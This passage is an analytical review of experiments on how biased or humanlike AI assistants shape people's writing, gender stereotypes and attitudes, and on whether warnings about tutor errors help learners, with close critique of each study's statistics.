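Suppose a student writes ten sentences about the female version of the photographer. Four are agentic, such as "She built and tested a circuit on her own", and six are communal, such as "She made new students feel welcome", so the agency score is 0.4. The essay is congruent if it recommends social work, where 84% of the workers are women, but not if it recommends electronics engineering (10% women) or photography (51%). An essay recommending engineering for the male version would be congruent.

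Both measures are rough. The classifier was right about 92% of the time on sentences from biographies, but a sentence about leading a supportive team could reasonably fit either category. The researchers also matched most job titles to the American statistics by hand. They put "politician" under managers of social and community services, so it counts as a female job.

### More stereotyped essays

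The students who worked with the biased assistant had the largest agency gap and the highest congruence rate:

| Group | Mean score, men | Mean score, women | Agency gap | Stereotype congruence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | .750 | .632 | .117 | 45.0% (18 of 40) |
| Neutral assistant | .676 | .644 | .032 | 39.0% (16 of 41) |
| Biased assistant | .723 | .481 | .242 | 71.4% (30 of 42) |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the biased assistant produced a significantly larger agency gap than either the neutral assistant or no AI. The evidence is strong for the first comparison but weaker for the second. The gap was 0.125 larger with the biased assistant than without AI, but the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.27 for that difference. Scores for essays about women were significantly lower with the biased assistant than without AI (p = .037).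 The congruence rate was also significantly higher (p = .024), although this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for three comparisons.

The evidence is poor for the researchers' further suggestion that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping below the level of students writing alone. The congruence rates of 39% and 45% are statistically indistinguishable, and their order reverses if the cut-off for a stereotypical job is 55% instead of 60%. The agency gap did shrink, but mostly because essays about men became less agentic.

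A low congruence rate doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Students with the neutral assistant recommended stereotypically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. If every student recommended engineering for every graduate, the rate would be about 50%, since half the graduates are men. Those recommendations could still be biased, depending on whether engineering suits the biographies.

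### Why only the women's scores fell

The wider gap with the biased assistant came entirely from essays about women. These essays scored about 0.15 lower on average than those written without AI, while scores for essays about men did not change significantly.

The assistant's own writing helps to explain this. Before the experiment, Hossain and colleagues had both versions of the model write 800 career plans each. Switching from the neutral to the biased instructions cut the average score for women from .591 to .288 but hardly changed the score for men, which went from .610 to .631. Students writing about men without AI scored .750. Although the biased model was instructed to treat men as driven and ambitious, its essays about men were less agentic than those students wrote unaided, so drawing on them would not have raised the men's scores.

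The recommended jobs also changed mostly for women. Students using the biased assistant recommended stereotypically female jobs for 70% of the women, compared with 15% among students using the neutral one. The share of men recommended stereotypically male jobs rose only from 62% to 74%.

Scores for women varied a good deal among students with the biased assistant, but slightly more among students who had no AI. Hossain and colleagues take the spread in the first group as a sign that some students resisted the bias more than others, but such differences aren't needed to explain it.

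Most participants were men (89 of 123). The agency gap was about as large when the researchers analysed only the men's essays. The 34 women were split between three groups, which is too few to tell whether women are more or less susceptible than men.

### What the students noticed

After writing, students could answer an optional question about whether they had noticed anything unusual in the AI's suggestions. Nobody in either AI group reported anything. Some may have had doubts and skipped the question. Each student also saw advice about only one graduate, and so had little chance of seeing a pattern.

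Students knew that the AI had influenced their writing, though they were unaware of its slant. On a five-point scale where 4 means "quite a bit", the biased group rated its influence at 3.90 on average and the neutral group at 4.07.

### Copying or learning

Hossain and colleagues say that students "can unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" in this way. An internalised stereotype becomes part of a person's own thinking and affects what they later write without help. The experiment can't show this, because nobody wrote anything afterwards without the assistant.

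The alternative explanation is that students simply used the assistant's text. The researchers argue that the recommendations reflect students' own judgement because students wrote the final version, but students could have pasted in half of that version from the assistant. The survey asked how much students had edited the AI's suggestions and whether they had asked it to write the plan, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

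A rough calculation shows how far copying could go towards explaining the results. Suppose a share s of each essay comes straight from the assistant, and the student writes the rest exactly as students without AI did. The expected score is then

s × (assistant's score) + (1 − s) × (score without AI).

For women in the biased group, this is s × .288 + (1 − s) × .632. It equals the observed .481 when s is about 0.44. The same share also predicts the other three averages fairly well:

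| Essays | Predicted if 44% is copied | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Men, biased assistant | .698 | .723 |
| Men, neutral assistant | .688 | .676 |
| Women, neutral assistant | .614 | .644 |

Chance could easily account for differences this small. Copying a little under half of the text would produce roughly the published scores even if no student had learned anything. This doesn't prove that the students copied, since a student who absorbed the assistant's view of the graduate and wrote every word herself could get the same score.

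Comparing each essay with the student's chat would help show whether the student copied from the assistant. High overlap in the career plans would point to copying, though low overlap could still mean that the student had paraphrased. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) made a similar comparison and found that people who saw an AI suggestion wrote texts closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment than people who saw none. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer instead of an outline.

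The decisive test of whether students have absorbed the assistant's bias is a second essay written without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports an experiment of this kind, though not about stereotypes. 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay, some with AI and some without. A week later, they all wrote another essay on the same subject without AI.

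In the first essays, access to AI raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated by 22 percentage points. This difference was gone in the second essays, but students who had access to AI for the first ones still got better marks. Their advantage was 0.34 standard deviations in the first essays and 0.24 in the second, so they had retained some of the knowledge. Students who had mostly let the AI write for them kept no advantage in essay quality, although they were a small group and had chosen to use it that way.

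The same design would work for stereotypes. Students who had used the biased assistant would write a second career plan, alone, for a different graduate. If their agency gap fell back to about .117, they had probably been copying the assistant, but if it stayed well above that, they had learned something from it. Researchers would need a separate measure to tell whether the students' beliefs about women had changed.

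There is some evidence that people can keep a machine's bias. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants used a biased AI to help diagnose a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples had more dark or more light cells. When they later did the task alone, they repeated the AI's errors. According to a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), this happened even though the errors were noticeable and people could do the task well without help.

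Students already know the stereotypes about men and women before they use a chatbot, whereas participants in the disease study had no earlier opinions about the disease. Even students who wrote without AI used more agentic language about men than about women, though the difference was only just significant (p = .045). For students, learning from the assistant would mostly mean relying more on a stereotype they already knew.

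### What an ordinary chatbot might do

One assistant in the career-plan study had instructions to stereotype by gender and the other had instructions not to, so neither behaved like an ordinary chatbot. For students who use ChatGPT at home, the most useful comparison would have been a third assistant with no instructions about gender.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, tested four models without such instructions. They made 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, varying the candidate's first name and pronouns but not the qualifications. All four models suggested higher salaries for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the career-plan study, to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

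The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They tended to put remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men. The requests contained nothing about anybody's family or preferences.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to a person who has expressed no preference is discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are answering the objection that the models may just be predicting what men and women tend to want. That objection is somewhat persuasive for flexible hours, which many women do want, but it can't justify suggesting a lower salary.

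So an ordinary chatbot can treat men and women differently in career advice without being prompted to. The study did not test how people use the advice, so how much of this difference would reach students' essays is unknown. The copying calculation suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an assistant widens students' agency gap only if its own gap is wider than theirs. The gap was .343 for the biased model, .117 for students without AI, and .019 for the neutral model. Nobody has measured it for an uninstructed model.

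### Predictive text in stories

Writers also bring their own stereotypes, which may remain in the text even when an assistant avoids them. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2026, analysed short stories that 414 people wrote on their phones. Most participants saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each story, the researchers set the suggestions to follow a stereotype or go against it, for example with "he" or "she" for a doctor.

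The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one:

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Anti-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Anti-stereotypical suggestions made a large difference, but men still outnumbered women in all three roles. For the detective and the president, participants were also less likely to accept a word that made the character a woman than one that made the character a man.

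The stereotypical suggestions in this study had no significant effect on the characters' gender, although Hossain and colleagues cite the study as showing that biased predictive text increased stereotypical content. The ratio of men to women among presidents rose from 14.7 to 34.3, but the ratios and group sizes imply 44 men and three women without suggestions, and 103 men and three women with them. People writing alone already made nearly all their presidents men, so the suggestions could hardly add to the stereotype.

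This fits the rule of thumb from the career plans, where the assistant influenced students most when its suggestions differed from what they would have written anyway. But a single word is much easier to ignore than a finished paragraph, and Baumler and Daumé note that longer suggestions may have more influence. An assistant that drafted whole stories about female presidents might well have reversed the ratio.

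People could also accept part of a suggestion and refuse the rest. When the software suggested a threatening female president, participants wrote more female presidents than they did without suggestions, but made them benevolent.

Removing bias from the suggestions would therefore leave much of it in the stories. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if the software suggested male and female detectives equally often, about 25.5% of the detectives in the stories would be women. That is close to the share in the United States, 26.3%, so it is a failure only if the aim is equal numbers rather than a realistic picture. A career plan is different because it concerns one person with known abilities, and the share of women in a profession is no reason to steer a woman away from it.

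Participants who rated their English as elementary overrode the software's suggestions less often than any other group. People still learning a language may accept a suggested word because they trust the software's grammar, and so also accept the gender it gives the character.

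## Chatbots that change beliefs about social groups

A student may write, with an assistant's help, that a female graduate is suited to social work, and still believe that women make good engineers. To find out whether the assistant has changed the student's beliefs, researchers have to ask what the student thinks as well as read what the student wrote.

### Slanted suggestions and the writer's own opinion

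In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Williams-Ceci and five colleagues asked about 2,500 people to write about public controversies and give their own views. Some participants saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted towards one side. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

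Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people who saw the slanted suggestions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. A shift of that size would result if half the participants moved by one point, for example from neutral to mild agreement, and the other half did not move. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice that their opinion had changed.

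Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that people's attitudes shifted even when researchers warned them about the bias before or after they wrote. One likely reason is that an argument about the death penalty can be slanted without containing a false statement, so a reader watching for misinformation may find nothing to reject.

The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. The usual explanation is that people persuade themselves when they put a view into their own words, which psychologists call the "saying-is-believing" effect. But Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text, so self-persuasion can't fully explain the effect. Differences in who ignored the suggestions probably don't explain this shift either, because people who disagreed with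 the AI were presumably the most likely to ignore it, which should have made this group look less influenced than it was.

These topics are policies, and a person can change her mind about standardised testing without changing her view of a social group. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) comes closer to studying beliefs about a social group. In the study, 672 people used autocomplete to help them evaluate the résumés of Jennifer and John, two applicants for a financial analyst job. The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned each participant suggestions that featured stereotypically male traits (such as "analytical"), stereotypically female ones (such as "supportive") or neutral ones.

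People who wrote with the male-trait suggestions rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as leader more often and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her, which Liu and colleagues interpret as backlash against a woman who doesn't fit the stereotype. So the suggestions affected judgements and decisions as well as wording. But these judgements were about one woman, and people can decide Jennifer is unusually analytical without changing their opinion of women in general.

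### A chatbot that states the stereotype

*Stereo-typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether people believe a chatbot's claim about a whole group. The 990 participants used a chatbot that endorsed the false stereotype that men outperform women in mathematics. Some saw the answer appear gradually, as if someone were typing it, and the others saw it without this animation. Women who saw the animation believed the stereotype more and were more willing to share it.

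The claim was the same with and without the animation, so the difference must come from the way the chatbot presented it. Measuring how much the claim itself changed people's minds would require a third group that never heard it.

Designers give chatbots many humanlike features besides typing. *Beyond Words* (2025), a paper on typing behaviour in chatbots, summarises earlier research in which humanlike avatars, a conversational tone and emotional cues made chatbots seem more trustworthy, intelligent and useful. None of these features is evidence that an answer is right. The typing animation appears with both true and false answers, so it should not change a learner's confidence in the answer.

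Williams-Ceci and colleagues later extended this work in four experiments with 2,774 American adults, described in *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*. The main outcome was the perceived accuracy of the stereotype in the chatbot's response. Politically conservative women thought the stereotype was more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men did not show this effect.

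### Perceived mind and trust

The researchers explain the effect as a chain. Lifelike features make the chatbot seem to have a mind, which makes it seem trustworthy, which makes its claim seem accurate. They tested this with mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a feature into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b).

Here a is how much the feature raises a rating such as perceived mind, and b is how much belief in the claim rises with each extra point on that rating. The indirect effect is a × b. Suppose the lifelike version scores half a point higher on perceived mind, and each extra point goes with 0.2 points more belief. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points of belief.

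Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* reliable, but not the estimate of *b*. A high opinion of computers in general may lead some people both to see more mind in a chatbot and to believe more of what it tells them. People may also rate a source as more trustworthy because they already agree with its claim. The mediation result therefore fits the proposed chain but doesn't prove it.

This matters most for the last experiment, in which the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and liberal women were "indirectly influenced". An indirect effect can exist without an overall change in belief. If the lifelike features in the example also irritated people enough to lower their belief by 0.1 points, the total effect would be zero. The evidence that humanlike chatbots can strengthen stereotypes is therefore weaker for liberal women than for conservative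 women.

### Why conservative women

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that social identity threat, the discomfort of having one's own group devalued, has to coincide with a political outlook that makes the stereotype easier to believe.

| Group | Stereotype | Targets the group? | Fits its politics? | Effect of lifelike features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative women | Maths | Yes | Yes | Higher belief |
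| Liberal women | Maths | Yes | No | None found |
| Conservative men | Maths | No | Yes | None found |
| Liberal women | A different one | Yes | Yes | Indirect only |

The researchers call the model speculative, and there are simpler explanations for parts of the pattern. Conservative men might have found the maths claim about equally believable from any chatbot, which would leave lifelike features little room to raise their belief. It is also unclear why a threat would make women believe a claim that demeans them, since one might expect them to argue back. A good test would be to measure how threatened each woman felt and check whether that predicted her answer.

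The claim about who is affected also changed as the work grew. *Stereo-Typing*, a 2025 conference abstract by Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues on the first 990 people, reports the effect for women generally (p < .001). *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*, a version with two experiments and 2,065 people, limits it to conservative women.

Both claims can be right. If a third of the women were conservative and the animation raised their belief by 0.6 points, while the other women's belief didn't change, the average for all women would rise by 0.2 points. But it matters whether the researchers predicted an effect among conservative women. They preregistered both experiments in the two-experiment version, which is reassuring if the plan for the second experiment named this subgroup.

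If each version kept the participants of the one before, the last two experiments had only 709 people in total, or about 350 each. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions of a chatbot if everyone in it belongs to the group of interest. It is much less likely to detect such a difference among liberal women if they are only part of the sample.

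Williams-Ceci and colleagues recommend that developers make chatbots less humanlike. Removing an animation is easy, but a feature that makes false claims more believable may do the same for true ones. Without it, a tutor might be less convincing about everything, and learners would be no better at telling which claims to doubt.

### Advice that amplifies a stereotype or reverses it

The maths chatbot only ever supported the stereotype. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested advice both for and against stereotypes. In four online experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young white adults they did not know and chose the words that best fitted their first impression of each person's character.

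The words came from a list of 48 traits that other people had already rated from 1 (strongly associated with the female stereotype) to 5 (strongly associated with the male one). A participant's bias was

mean rating of traits chosen for men − mean rating of traits chosen for women.

All participants first judged 24 faces alone, and each group showed some bias in the stereotypical direction. They then judged 24 new faces with recommendations that the researchers had prepared beforehand, but that participants believed came from an AI that analysed faces. In the first two experiments, each recommendation was two highlighted words out of six. In the last two, it was a description of about 30 words that GPT-3.5 had written around three traits the researchers supplied.

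Participants' bias grew when the advice matched the stereotypes. When the advice gave women male-typed traits and men female-typed traits, the bias reversed, and participants described the women in more masculine terms than the men. Both results appeared in all four experiments.

Neutral advice had a less consistent effect. In the third experiment, where GPT-3.5 had to use the supplied words verbatim, neutral descriptions removed any detectable bias. In the fourth, where GPT-3.5 had more freedom in its wording, participants chose the neutral traits less often and their bias persisted.

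Allan and colleagues also compared how much of the advice's bias showed up in participants' choices. They divided participants' bias by the bias in the recommendations:

| Experiment | Form of advice | People | Advice matching stereotypes | Advice against stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted words | 203 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Highlighted words | 191 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5, supplied words kept | 192 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
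| 4 | GPT-3.5, free wording | 196 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The researchers conclude that advice spreads more easily when it reinforces a stereotype, although the gap was significant only in the first two experiments. But this measure would produce a gap even if people followed both kinds of advice equally often. Let A be the bias in the recommendations, b the participants' own bias, and s the share of their choices that come from the advice. The two figures are then

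s + (1 − s) × b/A for advice that matches the stereotypes, and

s − (1 − s) × b/A for advice that goes against them.

The participants' own bias adds to the first figure and subtracts from the second. In the second experiment, setting s to 0.375 and b/A to 0.136 gives exactly the published figures of 0.46 and 0.29. So a modest bias among participants is enough to explain the gap, even if they don't especially resist advice that challenges stereotypes.

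Participants also chose the recommended traits for men less often when those traits challenged the male stereotype. For women, whether the traits challenged the stereotype made no difference. Allan and colleagues take this as a sign that people are more attached to male stereotypes, perhaps because decades of campaigning have mainly challenged female ones. Here too, participants count as having followed the advice even if they would have picked a stereotypically male trait for a man anyway.

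Explanations seemed to increase the influence of recommendations that went against the stereotypes. These recommendations had more influence in the third experiment, which presented them as GPT-3.5 descriptions, than in the second, which presented them as bare words. Recommendations that fit the stereotypes had about the same influence in both. But the participants in the second experiment came from a different recruitment site and were about 15 years older on average than those in the third, so the descriptions may not be the only cause of the difference.

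The reversal gives some hope that a well-designed tutor could weaken stereotypes. However, participants could see the AI's advice while they chose their words, and they never judged faces without it afterwards. They knew nothing about the strangers, and no answer could be shown to be wrong, so accepting the AI's suggestion was an easy way to finish. As with the career plans that students wrote with a biased assistant, participants may have used the advice without any lasting change in their beliefs.

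*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a design that partly addresses this problem. On each of 300 trials, participants first decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed. Because they always answered first, the researchers could also see whether their unaided judgements drifted, and the paper reports that interacting with the biased AI increased people's bias. The task was to judge facial expressions, though, and people hold fewer firm opinions about those than about men and women.

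### Animal stories with almost no females

A chatbot can also present a slanted picture of the world without claiming anything. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six LLMs continue a story that began with a talking animal saying it must go somewhere, such as the river. They varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences. Software then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal.

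An earlier survey had given people almost the same opening, always with the river as the destination. The table shows the percentage of stories in each category:

| Who continued the story | Neutral or no pronoun | He | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 |
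| All six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 |
| 1,327 people, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 |

Finkley and colleagues say that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. In the river stories alone, they were just under five times less likely. The models also wrote somewhat fewer males than people did in those stories. They mostly replaced females with animals of no stated gender, so among characters with a stated gender, males outnumbered females by about 11 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the human stories. The human writers were volunteer readers of a data-journalism website, so other writers might produce a different ratio.

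The researchers suspect developers have trained models to avoid stating a gender when it is unclear. Melanie Walsh, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2026) that outsiders can only "poke at" these models, so this remains a guess. If they are right, a measure meant to prevent bias has removed most of the female characters. Finkley and colleagues would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly.

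Parents already use tools such as Google's Gemini Storybook to make stories for their children. If a child hears ten stories and each has a 2.8% chance of a female lead, there is about a 75% chance that none will have one. At the human rate of 13.4%, that chance is about 24%. Real bedtime stories are longer than three sentences, and parents can ask for a heroine, so these figures are only a rough guide to what families hear.

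The study measured what the models wrote and did not test how it affected readers, so it is evidence only of exposure. A child who hears about male bears every night may come to think of bears or heroes as male, or may not be affected.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues tested a similar kind of exposure with pictures in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. In three studies, 1,881 people used a simulated image generator. The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared when someone requested, say, a physicist, and then measured participants' implicit gender bias. Implicit bias concerns the associations people make automatically, which can differ from the beliefs they state. The researchers conclude that biased output can affect implicit bias.

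### Children and later beliefs

Most participants in these experiments were adults, and the researchers usually measured the effect during the task or soon afterwards. A schoolchild who uses a tutor for years could be more affected, because she hears the same slant many times and has less experience to judge it by. She could also be less affected if teachers, friends and family contradict the chatbot, or if the effect of each conversation fades quickly.

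Some evidence on children comes from research without AI. In Jarvis and Master (2021), on girls' interest in science and technology, Master reports an experiment in which just hearing a stereotype about a computer science activity made girls less interested in trying it. This suggests that a single remark can affect what a child wants to do, at least for a while. The girls may have lost interest without believing the stereotype, perhaps because they expected others to think they didn't belong.

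Repeating the maths experiment with children would be hard to justify. Researchers who mislead participants normally tell them the truth at the end and rely on this to undo any harm, but in the autocomplete study people's attitudes had still shifted after they learned about the bias. A safer experiment could use invented groups. A tutor might tell pupils that people from one imaginary island are better at puzzles than people from another, using a humanlike voice for some pupils and plain text for others. A third group of pupils should hear nothing about puzzles. A month later, researchers could ask all the pupils which islander they would pick for a puzzle team, to see whether the belief had lasted.

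## Warning pupils that the tutor can make mistakes

The simplest defence against a tutor's errors is to tell learners to expect some, as ChatGPT does with a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Warnings did not stop slanted autocomplete suggestions from shifting adults' attitudes, but those attitudes concerned issues such as the death penalty, where there is no correct answer to check against as there is in maths. In autumn 2025, Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were using a maths tutor.

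### A tutor that made no mistakes

The pupils, aged 12 and 13, spent about half an hour over two lessons solving pairs of equations such as x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. Each time the software introduced one of three solution methods, it showed a message. For one group, the message began "Maddox can make mistakes, so be careful to read his messages thoughtfully" and then recommended thinking critically about the guidance. The control group saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!"

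The control group also saw a message, so the interruption and the request to read carefully are much less likely to explain any difference between the groups. But only the warning told pupils to think critically, so that advice could account for some of the effect.

Maddox's hints contained no errors, because the researchers had programmed them in advance instead of having an LLM generate them. Both groups used identical software and differed only in what they expected of it. Because there were no errors to catch, pupils' best strategy was to follow every hint, so the experiment could show some downsides of a warning but not whether it helps pupils catch mistakes.

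| Average per problem-solving step | Warned | Not warned | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 | .02 |
| Error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 | .61 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 | .39 |

The warned pupils asked for 45% more hints. The evidence for this is moderate because a strict correction for testing three outcomes would require a p-value below .017.

The difference may also have come mostly from a few pupils asking for many more hints, rather than from most pupils asking for slightly more. The researchers randomly picked 12 pupils in each of seven classes to receive the warning, or about 80 in total after absences. If 70 of them had behaved exactly like the control group and the other ten had asked for 3.5 hints per step, the average would have been 1.09 and the standard deviation about 1.27, almost exactly the published 1.26.

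Pupils took a test before practising, but many missed the one planned for afterwards because classes were cancelled. The researchers did not report scores from either test, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the warning affected learning.

### Reflection, uncertainty or dependence

It is odd that pupils would ask for more hints from a tutor they had been told could make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils may have questioned a hint and asked for another to clarify it, or that the warning made them more aware of their own uncertainty. They also mention help abuse, in which a pupil requests hints to avoid thinking. In many tutors of this kind, each hint reveals more, and the last one states the answer.

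Pupils could ask for the same number of hints for different reasons. Suppose Maddox suggests adding the two equations together. One pupil asks for the next hint to see whether it is consistent with the first. Another had planned a different method, now doubts it and wants reassurance. A third keeps clicking until 2x = 14 appears.

The other measures don't settle the matter. The warned pupils were slightly slower, which could mean they were reflecting more, but reading extra hints also takes time, and the difference could easily be chance. If the extra hints had made pupils more careful, they might have made fewer errors, but there was no sign of that. The tutor's logs could provide more evidence by showing how long pupils paused after each hint, whether they had tried the step first, and whether they ever entered something that contradicted the hint.

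A second hint from Maddox is also a poor check on the first, because both come from the same source. Pupils could have checked the answer much better by substituting x = 7 and y = 3 into both equations. A message telling them to do this would have been more useful than one telling them to be critical.

### A warning that applies to every answer

The warning "This tutor can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer the tutor gives. If a learner believes the warning, she has reason to trust every answer a little less, but no reason to doubt one more than another. In the terms used for the engineering students who judged AI solutions, the warning can move the threshold at which she rejects an answer, but it does not by itself improve d′, her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It can help her calibrate her trust only if it prompts her to check the answers and she is able to check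 them.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a longer warning on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Half read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of hallucinations. The others read only a general introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four.

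The pupils who had read about ChatGPT's limits accepted 49% of the wrong advice, compared with 56% in the control group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected 37% of the right advice, compared with 19% in the control group, which was a significant difference. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 for the pupils who had read about the limits and 0.7 for the control group. With so few pupils, that gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reading made pupils better at telling right advice from wrong.

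This drawback would be greater with a more accurate tutor. If only four answers in 100 were wrong, pupils who reacted in the same way would catch 0.3 more errors and reject 17 more right answers. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, so their extra thought seems to have partly reflected a general suspicion of the tutor.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found something similar with 131 adults who sorted images with help from a simulated AI. Telling people to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice made them perform worse than neutral instructions did. Partway through, the researchers made the advice much less accurate. Afterwards, both groups reported more trust in it than before, and less distrust.

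People may also report less trust in a chatbot without being less influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 adults discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. It had no significant effect on how far they thought they were in the right, or on their willingness to repair the relationship. The title slightly overstates the result, because the confidence intervals still allow a small reduction in the chatbot's influence, about as large as the reduction in trust. But if pupils' questionnaire answers show that they have become more sceptical of a tutor, a teacher can't assume that they now believe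 less of what it tells them.

### When a warning works

Some general warnings have worked. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their task of classifying tissue samples by the colour of their cells, with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. In their second experiment, half of the 198 participants read that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 30% for those who did not. When everyone later worked without the AI, the figures were about 14% and 28%, so the warning also reduced the bias that remained after the AI was removed.

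The wording also mattered. In an earlier experiment, people who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer of these mistakes than people who read nothing about its accuracy. Reading that 80% were correct, which is the same information, did not help significantly.

These participants could check the advice by looking at the sample, so the warning only had to make them look. The Estonian pupils had to solve a difficult puzzle to find out which advice was wrong. A beginner who reads an unfamiliar explanation is less able to check it than either group was. Even in the cell task, people in a third experiment who had a warning and a biased AI made more errors than people who had no AI.

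*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports mixed results that the same explanation would fit. In the study, 400 adults answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, the reminder made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. It brought no such improvement on the bean estimates, perhaps because people couldn't check those the way they could check an argument by rereading it, since some of the beans were hidden.

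Each participant saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect its effect to weaken with use because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, as this one would be with a good tutor.

A warning can be more selective if it names the kinds of question to worry about. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less willing to ask it higher-risk questions but didn't change their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. The trial measured intentions and did not test whether participants could judge an answer. Still, the selective change is closer to calibrated trust than a general loss of confidence would be. A school could do the same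 by telling pupils, for example, that its tutor often misreads diagrams.

Users seem to want more information than chatbots give them. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 10.1% thought that chatbots gave them enough information to judge an answer's trustworthiness "to a very great extent". Alternatives to a general warning include expressing doubt in the particular answers that deserve it and teaching learners to find errors themselves.

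### Practice in finding errors

In *AI-Generated Errors as a Learning Tool*, Sakibayev, Sakibayeva and Toybazarov gave members of a programming club at Zhetysu University in Kazakhstan code from ChatGPT with deliberate errors in it, such as missing brackets or a wrong comparison. The students had to find and fix the errors. The control group was the previous year's club, whose members had explained and improved ChatGPT's code. The two halves of the error-finding group averaged 7.8 and 9.3 out of 10 in their exams, and the two halves of the control group averaged 6.2 and 7.3.

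However, the groups took different exams. One group's exam included finding planted errors, which those students had practised for months, while the other group had to optimise or extend code. The marks therefore can't show that finding errors taught more programming. The statistics are also unreliable, because the paper reports p = .041 for a comparison with a t-value of 10.46, which would imply p < .0001.

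The students also knew that every piece of code was faulty, as pupils do with erroneous worked examples, so they practised finding errors but not judging whether there were any. Some errors, such as a missing bracket, would be caught by a compiler in any case. To test whether the practice carries over, researchers could give the students ordinary AI-written code some weeks later, only some of it faulty, and record what they accept.

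AlgoGPT, a coding tutor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, comes closer to this situation. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (Balakrishnan, Kway and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which the student explains in words what a program should do. An LLM then writes the program, with instructions to include subtle mistakes that a student might make, and the student must accept or reject the code.

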